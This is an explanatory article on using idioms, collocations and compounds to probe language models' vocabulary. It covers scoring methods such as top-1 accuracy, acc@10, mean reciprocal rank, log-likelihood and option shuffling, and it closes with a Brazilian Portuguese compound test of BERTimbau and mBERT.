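# Multiword expressions as a test of language models: how idioms and fixed phrases are scored and what vocabulary gaps they expose

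## Multiword expressions and why they test a language model's vocabulary

A multiword expression is a combination of two or more words whose meaning, grammar or choice of words can't be fully predicted from the separate words. English examples include "kick the bucket", "traffic light", "give up" and "by and large", and linguists have described similar phrases in languages all over the world. Speakers learn these expressions whole, much as they learn single words, so researchers use them to test language models. They often use a cloze test, which asks for a word that has been removed from a sentence. Here the missing word comes from a phrase that native speakers know. Grammar and a dictionary would not be enough to find it, so a model that supplies it has presumably come across the phrase before.

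### Kinds of multiword expression

The usual definition comes from Sag, Baldwin and colleagues (2002), in *Multiword Expressions: A Pain in the Neck for NLP* (natural language processing). *Multiword Expressions*, a handbook chapter by Baldwin and Kim (2010), adopts it and explains the ways a phrase can qualify. The phrase may contain something that is not an English word by itself, as "ad hoc" does. Its grammar may be odd, as in "by and large", which joins a preposition to an adjective but acts as an adverb. Its meaning may go beyond what its words supply. It may belong to one situation, as "all aboard" belongs to stations and docks. Or it may occur much more often than you would expect from its parts or from other ways of saying the same thing. Any one of these properties is enough. "Eat chocolate" has none of them, since "consume chocolate" and "munch on chocolate" work just as well.

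Authors name the subtypes differently. Sailer (2024), in *Idioms*, uses "idiom" for every multiword expression, including "Good morning!", while Baldwin and Kim avoid the word because its meaning varies so much. A narrower sense is more useful for testing, in which an idiom is a multiword expression whose meaning doesn't follow from its words, such as "kick the bucket" for dying. A collocation is a pairing whose meaning is clear but whose words are fixed by convention. For example, English speakers say "strong tea", not "powerful tea".

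Other labels describe the grammatical structure of a phrase. A noun compound combines two or more nouns into one, as in "golf club", and researchers often group adjective-noun pairs such as "open secret" with them. The relation between the parts is unstated and varies. A nut tree bears nuts, a clothes tree is a piece of furniture for hanging clothes on, and a family tree is a diagram. In a light-verb construction, the noun carries the meaning and the verb adds little, so "take a walk" means "walk". Many of these verbs also have a literal use. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) gives an example from Turkish, where the verb "give" used with "inspiration" means "inspire", but used with "pen" means handing over a pen. A verb-particle construction, or phrasal verb, joins a verb to a short word such as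 "up" or "off". Its meaning can be far from that of the verb alone, as in "polish off" a dessert, which means to finish it.

Phrases under all these labels vary in compositionality, the degree to which the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its words. "Kick the bucket" has very low compositionality. "Spill the beans" is a little higher, because someone who already knows that it means revealing a secret can match "spill" to revealing and "beans" to the secret. "Bus driver" is close to the top, though a speaker still has to know that it means someone who drives a bus rather than someone who drives like one. "Strong tea" is at least as transparent. Phrases with the same grammatical structure can differ in compositionality. Among verb-particle constructions, "make out" a cheque is opaque and "eat up" is nearly transparent. Baldwin and Kim describe two ways researchers have graded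 these constructions, by rating them from 0 to 10 and by sorting them according to whether the verb, the particle, both or neither contribute their ordinary meaning.

Position on this scale also affects how much a phrase's form can vary. Phrases whose meaning speakers can divide among the words tend to be flexible. *Dancing with Deer* (Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025), a chapter on how grammars should treat such phrases, gives the examples "the beans that Nathan spilled", which keeps its idiomatic sense, and "the bucket that Grandpa kicked", which loses it. A computer program therefore cannot store every expression as what Sag and colleagues call a "word with spaces" and look for that exact string.

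### Unpredictable meaning and unpredictable word choice

A phrase can be fixed in its meaning or in its choice of words. A learner who knows "kick", "bucket" and all of English grammar can still hear "kick the bucket" and not realise that someone has died. The same learner would understand "strong tea" at first hearing, but could not have predicted that English speakers say "strong" rather than "powerful". A question about meaning can therefore show whether a model knows an idiom, but not whether it knows a collocation such as "strong tea". To test a collocation, the tester has to make the model supply the word or choose between candidates.

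Baldwin and Kim's examples show how arbitrary word choice can be. English speakers say "many thanks" but not "several thanks", and "traffic light" although "intersection regulator" would describe the object well enough. "Flawless", "immaculate", "impeccable" and "spotless" are near-synonyms, yet only "impeccable" goes readily with "credentials". These choices also vary between languages. A business that is losing money is "in the red" in both English and Portuguese (*no vermelho*), but one that is making money is "in the black" in English and "in the blue" (*no azul*) in Portuguese, so an English speaker could know every Portuguese colour word and still get the phrase wrong.

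This arbitrariness leaves a trace in text that anyone can measure. Church (2011), in *How Many Multiword Expressions do People Know?*, describes a method that he and Patrick Hanks proposed in 1990, pointwise mutual information. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

If the words are independent, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. In Church's example, "nice house" appears about as often as expected from the frequencies of "nice" and "house", while "white house" appears far more often than its words' frequencies would predict. Language models learn from this kind of regularity, which is one reason to expect them to learn fixed phrases that occur often enough in their training text.

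### Language models, tokens and two senses of "vocabulary"

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its developers start with a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, and train it on a large amount of text. At each step, the network assigns probabilities to all the candidates for some position in the text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the candidate that actually appeared there. Nobody enters a grammar or a list of idioms, so any grammar or idioms the model learns come from these adjustments.

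Most current models, including those behind chatbots, predict what comes next. Given "She took the bull by the", such a model spreads its probability over everything that could follow, and a good model of English should put most of it on "horns". It has only the text to the left to go on. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence,

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

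so a tester can also compare two finished sentences, one with "strong tea" and one with "powerful tea", and see which the model rates as more probable.

A masked language model is trained to predict hidden parts of a text from what comes before and after them. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Given "She took the ___ by the horns", a masked model can use "horns" as well as "took". This makes masked models well suited to cloze tests with the gap at any point in a phrase, whereas next-word models are easiest to test when the last word is missing.

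Both kinds of model read and write tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Before training, developers run a program called a tokenizer over a sample of text to build a fixed list of tokens, in which common words appear whole and rarer ones in pieces. "Bucket" is probably a single token and "tenterhooks" several. In a cloze test, a masked model that has to fill one hidden token cannot answer with a word that its tokenizer splits, however often that word occurred in training.

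Idiom tests probe the expression inventory, meaning the set of multiword expressions that a speaker or a model knows. A model knows an expression if it completes, produces or interprets it as speakers do. This inventory is different from what engineers call the model's vocabulary, which is the tokenizer's list of tokens. The size of that list is a design decision. For example, BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT that Karakaş and Şimşek use, comes in versions with about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. A model can have "kick", "the" and "bucket" on its token list without knowing the idiom, and a model whose list lacks "tenterhooks" may still complete "on tenterhooks" piece by piece. Anyone can count the tokens on the list, but the expression inventory isn't stored as a list, so the only way to find out what is in it is to test the model.

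### How many expressions people know

Gaps in a model's vocabulary are judged by comparison with people, so it matters how many expressions people know. Church asks this question in the title of his paper but declines to give a number. The count depends on what counts as an expression and what it means to know one, and it grows with experience. In every collection of text he discusses, the number of different words keeps rising as the collection gets larger, and he expects the same of multiword expressions.

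*How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates that by the age of 20, a typical American who grew up speaking English has learned about 42,000 lemmas (dictionary words, not counting inflected forms) and 4,200 multiword expressions whose meaning is not transparent. Only the first figure comes from testing people. The researchers showed each of 221,268 participants 67 real words mixed with 33 invented ones and asked which they knew. After a correction for guessing, the median 20-year-old knew 68% of a list of 61,800 lemmas, or about 42,000. The list contained no multiword expressions, so the researchers relied on a count by Ron Martinez and Norbert Schmitt, who had found 505 non-transparent expressions among the 5,000 most frequent words of English. They applied the same proportion, about 10%, to the 42,000 lemmas, though it may well be different among rarer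 words.

Kuiper, McCann and colleagues (2003) report in *A Syntactically Annotated Idiom Database (SAID) v.1* that the linguist Ray Jackendoff put the number of phrases a native speaker knows at about the same order of magnitude as the number of single words, and that Igor Mel'čuk's estimate was ten times higher. They call both figures "guestimates". If we take Brysbaert's figure of 42,000 single words, Jackendoff's estimate comes to about 40,000 expressions and Mel'čuk's to about 400,000, compared with 4,200 for the lowest estimate.

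Much of that hundredfold spread is a matter of definition. Brysbaert and colleagues meant only expressions whose meaning is unclear from the words. Jackendoff (2010) argues that the mental lexicon must also hold fixed expressions with a plain meaning, such as "weapons of mass destruction" and "leave a message at the tone". Dictionaries give his view some support. Sag and colleagues found that 41% of the entries in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of English, consist of more than one word. Kuiper and colleagues drew 13,467 phrases from four dictionaries of idioms and phrasal verbs. But a dictionary pools what many people know, and no one has shown that any one speaker knows all of it.

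Jackendoff's order of magnitude seems the better guide for testing, since the tests include collocations and compounds as well as opaque idioms. Still, the uncertainty about the total limits how a score can be interpreted. Brysbaert and colleagues could convert 68% into 42,000 words because they sampled from a list they believed to be nearly complete. No comparable list of expressions exists, so completing 68% of the idioms in a test doesn't show how many expressions a model knows in total.

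### From a missing word to a vocabulary gap

A model's failure to complete a conventional phrase can be read as missing vocabulary because usage has settled, more or less arbitrarily, which words go together in such a phrase. Nobody can derive the phrase from the grammar and the meanings of its words, so if a model completes it correctly, the phrase appeared in its training text. By this argument, a model has a vocabulary gap when it cannot complete, produce or interpret a conventional expression that speakers know.

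Bonial and colleagues quote Charles Fillmore, Paul Kay and Mary Catherine O'Connor, who define the idiomatic as "something a language user could fail to know while knowing everything else". This makes idioms useful for testing a model's vocabulary. If a model handles grammar and the word "bucket" well elsewhere, neither can explain its failure to complete "kick the ___".

Treating a correct answer as evidence that a model has seen a phrase assumes that it had no other way to find the answer, while treating a failure as a vocabulary gap assumes that a model that knew the phrase would have produced the word under the test conditions. People do not reliably produce the words they know. Brysbaert and colleagues cite estimates that a person can use fewer than half of the words they understand. A model may likewise fail to supply a word and yet choose the right phrase from a list, so the result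 depends partly on the scoring method. Even where there is a gap, the test does not show whether the phrase was missing from the training text or occurred too seldom for the model to retain it.

The assumption that a model must know a phrase to answer correctly is weak for many phrases. People have fairly sharp intuitions about compounds they have never heard. Baldwin and Kim, for example, suggest that a "bed tree" is most plausibly a tree that beds are made from. Light verbs combine with groups of similar nouns, so anyone who has met "give a cry" and "give a moan" can work out "give a howl". "Up" in the sense of completion attaches to many verbs. Idioms also vary in how easy they are to guess, and "get the nod" is more transparent than "spill the beans". A model may therefore answer items like these correctly by sound inference, without remembering the phrase. Phrases like "ad hoc", whose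 parts hardly exist outside a few set phrases, are the least likely to be inferred this way.

Context also affects the results, since most tests present the phrase inside a sentence. A sentence about a funeral makes "bucket" easier to predict after "kicked the". Bonial and colleagues report that one example of use is enough for models, as for speakers, to generalise the meaning of a new expression, so an informative context can teach the item it is meant to test. Context can also mislead, because the same phrase can be idiomatic or literal. "Kim made a face" is an idiom if a policeman is looking on and a plain description in a pottery class, so a model that fills a gap with a sensible literal word may still know the idiom.

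Some fixed phrases have more than one acceptable form. Kuiper and colleagues note that a person can be in a bad or foul mood or temper, although "in a pleasant mood" is not a set phrase. British speakers lay the table, while Americans set it. Before "record", Baldwin and Kim rank "impeccable" and "spotless" as more probable than "immaculate", and "immaculate" as more probable than "flawless", so usage favors some words without making any one of them the only right choice. The handbook chapter *Idioms and collocations* points out that idioms also vary widely in collections of real text, enough to blur the line between idioms and free phrases. A test that accepts only the dictionary form will therefore mark some good English as wrong.

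The last assumption is that speakers know the phrases being tested. A model's failure on a phrase is a vocabulary gap only if they do. Testers often take their items from dictionaries, which contain regional, dated and rare expressions, and the figures above don't show whether an ordinary adult would know them. Whether a test meets this condition depends on whether its designers tried the items on native speakers, and on which speakers they chose.

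## How a model's answer is scored: exact match, top ten and multiple choice

When a model fills the gap in "take the bull by the ___", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the tester decides what counts as getting the phrase right. Some testers accept only the most probable word, and some accept the expected word anywhere in the top ten. Others supply a few options and check whether the model gives the expected one the highest probability. The same model can do badly under one rule and well under another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

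### Scores based on rank

Most cloze scores start from the rank of the expected word. The tester sorts the candidates from most to least probable and notes where the expected one comes. If a test has N gaps and rᵢ is the rank of the expected word in gap i, then

top-1 accuracy = (number of gaps where rᵢ = 1) / N

acc@k = (number of gaps where rᵢ ≤ k) / N

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

Accuracy at k (acc@k) gives full credit for any place in the first k, and k is usually 10. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives full credit for first place, half for second, a third for third and so on. Precision at k counts every acceptable word, whether or not it is the expected one, so someone has to judge all k candidates:

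P@k = average over gaps of (number of acceptable words among the first k) / k

Models that write their answers as text often give the tester no ranking, so they are usually scored by exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the expected string. For a one-token answer, this equals top-1 accuracy if the model always writes its most probable token. The English benchmark discussed later uses exact match on phrases in running text, as well as scores for partial similarity.

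In an invented example, a test has three gaps with one right answer each. Model A ranks the expected words 1st, 4th and 14th, so its top-1 accuracy is 1/3, its acc@10 is 2/3, and its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 1/14) / 3, or about 0.44. Model B ranks every expected word 2nd.

| Score | Model A (1st, 4th, 14th) | Model B (2nd, 2nd, 2nd) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.33 | 0 |
| acc@10 | 0.67 | 1 |
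| acc@20 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| P@10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Model A has the higher top-1 accuracy, the two models tie on acc@20, and model B does better on every other measure. Acc@10 changes abruptly at its cutoff. If model A's third word moved from 14th place to 11th, its acc@10 would stay at 0.67, but moving it to 10th would raise the score to 1.

Accuracy at k never falls as k grows, because the first twenty words include the first ten. P@k can fall, because it is the number of acceptable words divided by k, and a longer list may not contain more of them. When a gap has one right answer, at most one of the ten words can be acceptable, so P@10 can't exceed 0.1. Model B's 0.10 is therefore the highest possible score, although it looks low.

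In *Assessing Linguistic Generalisation in Language Models*, Wilkens, Zilio and Villavicencio (2023) used both kinds of score on a Brazilian Portuguese version of BERT. They measured acc@10 on compounds, where they expected one particular word, and P@10 on grammar, where a linguist accepted any word that fitted. For connecting words such as "however" and "if", precision fell from 100% for the first word to 54.17% for the first ten, since a language has a limited number of connectors. For adjectives that had to agree with a noun, precision rose from 77.53% to 89.67%, because the model's first choice was wrong more often than its later ones.

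Papers use different names for these scores. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced a widely used cloze test of factual knowledge called LAMA, reports "P@k". This usually means precision at k, the share of the first k answers that are right, but the paper scores each gap 1 if the expected word is in the first k and 0 otherwise, which is accuracy at k. A LAMA "P@10" of 0.6 is therefore possible on gaps with one right answer, where precision at 10 could not exceed 0.1.

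Guessing hardly affects these scores, because a model that ranked 30,000 tokens at random would put the expected one in its first ten about once in 3,000 gaps. But the expected token is harder to rank first on a longer list, and the models in the LAMA study had lists ranging from about 30,000 tokens to about 800,000. To compare them fairly, the study had every model rank only the 21,000 or so tokens that all the lists shared.

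### A large difference between top-1 and top-ten accuracy

If a model often ranks the expected word in its top ten but seldom first, it may know the phrase only weakly, or the context may allow other words. The score is the same in both cases, but only weak knowledge of the phrase is a vocabulary gap.

On LAMA's gaps based on Wikidata facts, the larger BERT model put the expected word first 32.3% of the time, while BERT had it in the first ten around 60% of the time. One miss looks like weak knowledge: for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the model ranked Rome just ahead of Florence, the right answer, with nearly equal probabilities. Two other answers were marked wrong only because of spelling or number. For the party of the politician Gordon Scholes, the expected answer was "Labor", but the model put "Labour" first and "Labor" fifth. For "English bulldog is a subclass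 of ___", it ranked "dogs" above "dog".

Comparisons between systems can also depend on how many answers are counted. On a small set of questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences for LAMA, a dedicated question-answering system ranked the correct answer first 37.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the larger BERT model. The gap was smaller when the correct answer could appear anywhere in the first ten, at 63.5% to 57.1%.

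Giving the same gaps to people helps show whether a model missed an answer because it lacks knowledge or because several words fit. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) used 3,085 ordinary sentences with the last word missing and at least 100 human answers to each. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often answered "hive", followed by "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". Many native speakers would fail a test that accepted only "hive". The models did differ from people, and Pythia-160M put the most common human answer first only 28% of the time. All the models in the study were small by current standards, so that figure doesn't show how recent ones would do. People should agree much more closely on a fixed phrase, and if they don't, the item is a poor test of that phrase.

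### Gaps with several right answers

Test designers can choose items carefully to reduce the number of good answers that a one-word test marks wrong. For *Memorization or Reasoning?*, a study of idioms in six languages, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) removed idioms whose last word had a valid alternative. For *EIFFEL*, a test of French idioms, Noel, Asher and colleagues (2026) added context instead. "It's not my cup of coffee" is a good sentence on its own, but it makes little sense after "I don't like dark chocolate", where "It's not my cup of tea" fits.

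Testers can also account for other correct answers when they score. The LAMA researchers removed the other correct answers they knew of before ranking the expected one, but correct answers missing from their data could still lower its rank. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) objects that such rankings tend to ignore how many words can fit a gap like "birds have ___", where both "legs" and "eyes" are correct.

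An older solution is to collect answers from several people and give credit according to how many of them chose each word. McCarthy and Navigli (2007), in *SemEval-2007 Task 10*, used it for a contest in lexical substitution, which means finding a word that could replace a given word in its sentence. Five native speakers of English each suggested up to three substitutes for 201 words, with ten sentences for each word. The competing systems had to come up with substitutes of their own, without a list to choose from. The contest had two main scores, "best" and "out of ten" (oot). If a vote is one annotator suggesting one word, then for each sentence

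best = (votes for the system's guesses) / (number of guesses × all votes)

oot = (votes for the system's guesses) / (all votes)

In McCarthy and Navigli's example, three annotators suggest "glad" as a substitute for "happy", two suggest "merry", one "cheerful" and one "jovial", for a total of seven votes. A system that guesses "glad" and "cheerful" matches four of those votes. Its "best" score is 4 / (2 × 7), or 0.286, because this measure divides the credit by the number of guesses. Its "out of ten" score is 4/7, or 0.57, because this measure allows up to ten guesses without penalty. A variant of "out of ten" gives a system a point if its list includes the annotators' most frequent answer, which is accuracy at ten with the expected word chosen by the annotators' votes.

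Jabbari, Hepple and Guthrie (2010), in *Evaluation Metrics for the Lexical Substitution Task*, pointed out that a perfect "best" answer usually scores well below 1. In the "happy" example, "glad" alone gets 3/7, or 0.43, and no answer can do better. They proposed dividing by the votes for the most popular answer instead of by all the votes, which gives "glad" a 1. They also objected that "out of ten" has no penalty for wrong guesses, so a system gains nothing by stopping when its good answers run out. Acc@10 has the same weakness. Wicentowski (2010), in *OOT Scoring*, a message to participants in a follow-up contest, reported that some participants in the 2007 contest had believed the ten guesses could include repeats, while others had believed they could not. Under a scorer that counts repeats, a system that lists two good words five times each scores five times as much as one that lists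 them once. McCarthy replied that the organisers had not thought of this in 2007 and that their scorer had given credit for duplicates.

The best systems scored only about 13% on the "best" measure, but the annotators didn't agree much either. Two annotators' suggestions overlapped by 27.75% on average. When three new judges rated a sample, they called 28% of the systems' substitutes good or reasonable, and 22% of the original annotators' suggestions bad. The annotators also marked words that belonged to a longer fixed phrase. Their agreement was 92.30% on whether there was such a phrase, but only 44.13% on its exact form, so a test that requires an exact match on a whole expression may mark reasonable answers wrong.

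Scoring answers by people's votes would also suit tests of fixed phrases, provided the votes came from people completing the phrase rather than replacing a word in it. In lexical substitution a synonym is a right answer, but in a test of "strong tea" the synonym "powerful" is the mistake the tester is looking for.

### Answers longer than one token

A masked model can't fill a single gap with a word that its tokenizer splits, so it may fail an item on "tenterhooks" even if it has learned the phrase. The problem is worse in some languages than in others. *Common Sense Beyond English* notes that concepts of several tokens are very common in many languages, and gives the Chinese word for "library" as an example. *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?* (2019) checked cloze answers by hand and found that the model did well on grammatical words but failed completely on content words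 made of longer sequences of pieces.

The simplest remedy is to keep only items with a one-token answer. The LAMA researchers did this because producing several tokens involves extra settings, such as how many partial answers to consider at once, which would have obscured what the model knew. The restriction is a serious drawback for idiom tests because it tends to exclude rare words like "tenterhooks", and with them the items that a model is least likely to get right by inference.

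A tester can also insert as many gap markers as the answer has tokens and combine the probabilities, though the number of markers then reveals the answer's length. *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (2023) compared this with using a single marker for the whole word. The single marker put the right answer first very slightly more often but did worse on the other measures. The study also tried combining the token probabilities by taking the average, the highest or only the first. Taking the first worked clearly better than taking the highest, which may come from a token that doesn't separate the options, such as "player" in "volleyball player" and "golf player".

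Scoring only the first token is common, and it can make a test too easy. A model that was about to write "tent" would get credit for "tenterhooks" if that word begins with the token "tent". Kim and colleagues used a version of this rule, counting an idiom as memorised by an open model if the first token of its last word was among the model's five most probable tokens. For models they could reach only through a company's service, they instead collected five answers and required at least one to begin with that token. Jacobs and colleagues also scored first tokens only, and judged the distortion negligible because most of their human answers were common words of one token. The distortion could be considerable in tests of idioms with rare words, and it will differ between models because tokenizers split words differently.

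### Choosing among options by log-likelihood

In a multiple-choice test the tester supplies the answers, so a model can't lose points for a good word that nobody thought of. The usual method for models without training as chatbots is log-likelihood scoring. The tester puts each option after the text x and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens a₁, a₂, … aₘ:

ℓ(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁ … aₘ₋₁)

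The model's answer is the option with the highest total. Some papers call this cloze scoring, although the model is choosing from a list. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that each option is scored without the others in the prompt, so their order can't affect the result.

If the gap is in the middle of a sentence, the sum has to continue to the end of the sentence. In "throw ___ out with the bathwater", a next-word model can't use "bathwater", which comes after the gap, to predict the missing words. But "out with the bathwater" is much more probable after "the baby" than after "the towel", so a total for the whole sentence includes that difference. Noel and colleagues score their French idioms this way.

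Each extra token lowers the total, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so short options tend to get higher raw log-likelihoods. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three tokens of "tenterhooks" have probabilities 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9 after "she was on", and that the distractor "carpets" is one token with probability 0.012. The totals are −4.82 for "tenterhooks" and −4.42 for "carpets", so "carpets" counts as the model's answer.

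Length normalisation divides an option's total log-probability by its number of tokens. "Tenterhooks" then scores −1.61 and "carpets" still scores −4.42, so the right answer ranks higher. But the division can overcorrect. A three-token distractor with token probabilities of 0.0001, 0.95 and 0.95 would average −3.10 and also rank above "carpets", though it is more than a hundred times less probable. Its last two tokens raise the average because they are easy to predict once the first is there.

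Lengths in tokens depend on the tokenizer, so some testers divide scores by the number of characters or bytes instead. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes these alternatives, which have flaws of their own. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, reports that dividing by characters slightly improves some models' scores on a set of yes-or-no questions only because "yes" has one more letter than "no". *Under the Influence* (2026), which compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, found false passes with both summed and length-normalised scores. Summed scores gave them on some items because the tokenizer split "himself" but left the other reflexive pronouns whole. Length-normalised scores gave them where the grammatical sentence was longer. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question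 Answering* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, normalising helped when the right option was shorter and hurt when it was longer, with little or no gain on average. For an idiom test, options of equal length are the safest choice.

### Synonyms that split the probability

Options can also lose probability to words that aren't on the list. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) names this problem after its title and illustrates it with the question of what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle", and a person picks "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which means nearly the same and is far more common. "Whirlpool bath" may therefore score below "puddle".

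They correct for this by dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". This ratio is essentially the pointwise mutual information that Church and Hanks used to find word pairs like "white house". "Whirlpool bath" is improbable after almost anything, so even a modest probability after this question is a large rise. In tests on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the corrected score gave the best or joint best result on between 62.5% and 87% of the datasets, depending on the model. On a set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 model got 33.2% right with raw probability and 58.0% with the corrected score. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, the same model got 57.6% with raw probability, 53.5% with the correction and 77.2% with length normalisation.

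It is less certain that competition between synonyms explains these gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested the idea by reversing cause-and-effect questions. In the original version, the model chose how "The bar closed because" continues. In the reversed version, it compared how probable "the bar closed" was after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3am so". Both options now had the same ending, so other wordings could not take probability from only one of them. If competition had been lowering the scores obtained with raw probability, reversing the questions should have raised them. Scores rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three. This may be partly because "so" and "because" are not exact opposites and some reversed sentences were less natural.

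*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple way to check whether competition from synonyms could have changed a model's choice on a given question. If the total probability of all strings that aren't options is smaller than the difference between the top two options, competition can't have changed the choice, because the runner-up would still be behind even if all those strings were synonyms of it.

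In tests of multiword expressions, the effect of synonyms competing for probability depends on the answer options. If a model has to choose the meaning of "kick the bucket", the option "to die" loses probability to "to pass away" and many other paraphrases, which distorts the score. In a completion test, this competition is what the test measures. "Strong" and "powerful" compete for the place before "tea", and a model that has learned the collocation gives "strong" the higher probability.

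### Lettered options, chance and shuffling

Testers can avoid length and synonym effects by listing the options with letters and having the model answer "A", "B", "C" or "D". Every answer is then one token, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argues that this separates how good an option is as an answer from how probable it is as text. Weaker models often can't handle the format, though. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found that scoring the full text of the options gave more informative results for small models, while letters became competitive for larger ones. They also scored six small Norwegian models in two ways that differed in format, normalisation and several other settings, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other.

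Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. With n options, a random guesser gets 1/n of the questions right on average, or 25% for four options. To correct for this, a tester can rescale a score y to (y − b) / (1 − b), where b is the chance level, so that random guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect result scores 1. A score of 70% on four-option questions becomes 60%.

On a multiple-choice test with n options, a model that never sees the question can score far from 1/n, because the options differ in ways unrelated to the question. Holtzman and colleagues measured this by having models choose without the passage or question. On HellaSwag, which offers four endings, the largest GPT-3 model picked the right one 43.5% of the time. On the school science questions, also with four options, it scored 10.6%. Anyone who builds an idiom test can run the same check by scoring the options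 without the idiom.

The order of lettered options can also change a model's answer. Kim and colleagues therefore ask the model each five-option question three times, shuffling the options so that the right one is in a new position each time. The model gets credit only if it is right in all three rounds. A model that guesses independently at random in each round has a 0.8% chance of getting credit (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20% in a single round. A model that always answers "A" never gets credit, since the right option is in that position at most once.

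The 0.8% assumes that the three guesses are independent, and they may not be. A model that doesn't know the idiom might pick the same option every time because that option shares a word with the idiom or sounds plausible. If the option is no more likely than the others to be right, the model still has a 20% chance of being right all three times. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) examined 41 models on 12 multiple-choice tests and found that more accurate models changed their answers less often when the options were reordered. It also found questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order.

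Shuffling also lowers the scores of models with partial knowledge. If a model has an independent 70% chance of being right in each of three rounds, it gets all three right 34% of the time. At 90%, it does so 73% of the time. A three-round score is therefore not comparable with an ordinary multiple-choice score, even when the questions are the same.

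## Brazilian Portuguese: guessing the missing half of a compound

The Brazilian Portuguese test by Wilkens and colleagues hides one word of a two-word compound in a sentence, and the model has to predict it from all the tokens available to it. The researchers used the test to measure the multiword vocabulary of three masked language models, two of them popular with Brazilian developers. The best model ranked the hidden word first in only about half of the sentences, and the researchers concluded that it had problems with its vocabulary of multiword expressions. Some of the failures are probably due to missing vocabulary, but others may come from the way the test works.

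### The compounds and the gaps

The 33 compounds come from LexSubNC, an earlier dataset in which people rated each compound from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (compositional). Wilkens's team kept only compounds with an average rating below 1. They include *pão duro* ("hard bread"), a stingy person, and *pé quente* ("hot foot"), someone who brings good luck. A model has little chance of inferring such phrases, since stinginess has no obvious connection to bread.

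For each compound the researchers searched Corpus Brasileiro, a collection of Brazilian Portuguese text, shuffled the results and picked five complete sentences of different lengths. That gave 165 sentences. They ran each one twice, hiding a different word of the compound each time. In one sentence, a speaker has first-hand news (*uma notícia em primeira mão*) for a president. It produces two gaps:

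- Presidente, trago uma notícia em ___ mão.
- Presidente, trago uma notícia em primeira ___.

The model should supply *primeira* ("first") in one version and *mão* ("hand") in the other. The researchers took its ten most probable words for each gap and checked whether the hidden word came first (top-1 accuracy) and whether it was among the ten (acc@10).

The visible word narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it, because several compounds share a word. *Sangue azul* ("blue blood") and *sangue frio* ("cold blood") both begin with *sangue*, so when the second word is hidden, only the rest of the sentence can show which is meant. The test also includes both *pé quente* and its opposite, *pé frio* ("cold foot"), a person who brings bad luck. If the sentence doesn't show which kind of luck the person brings, a native speaker would have to guess too.

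### The three models

BERTimbau is a version of BERT for Brazilian Portuguese. It comes in two sizes, Base with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and Large with 335 million. Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo (2019, *Portuguese Named Entity Recognition using BERT-CRF*) built its list of about 30,000 tokens from 200,000 Portuguese Wikipedia articles, then trained both sizes on brWaC, a collection of 3.53 million Brazilian web documents containing 2.68 billion tokens.

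BERTimbau Base started from multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google had already trained on about a hundred languages, and BERTimbau Large started from the trained English BERT. mBERT is also the third model in the compound test. Comparing it with BERTimbau Base is close to comparing one network before and after long training on Brazilian Portuguese, except that the token list also changed.

These models are now old. *NorBERTo* (2026) presents a newer Portuguese model trained on 331 billion tokens, more than 120 times the size of brWaC. Still, *BERTomelo* (2026) describes BERTimbau as widely used, and NeuralMind's *BERTimbau Base*, the download page for the smaller version, shows 241,625 downloads in one month. The compound scores matter to people who use BERTimbau, but they don't show how well current chatbots handle compounds.

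### The scores

The table's last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the number of sentences in which the hidden word was not among the model's first ten answers.

| Model | Hidden word | Top-1 accuracy | acc@10 | Outside the top ten (of 165) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTimbau Base | first | 40.00% | 57.58% | 70 |
| BERTimbau Base | second | 45.45% | 64.24% | 59 |
| BERTimbau Large | first | 52.73% | 65.45% | 57 |
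| BERTimbau Large | second | 51.52% | 67.27% | 54 |
| mBERT | first | 6.67% | 16.97% | 137 |
| mBERT | second | 3.64% | 11.52% | 146 |

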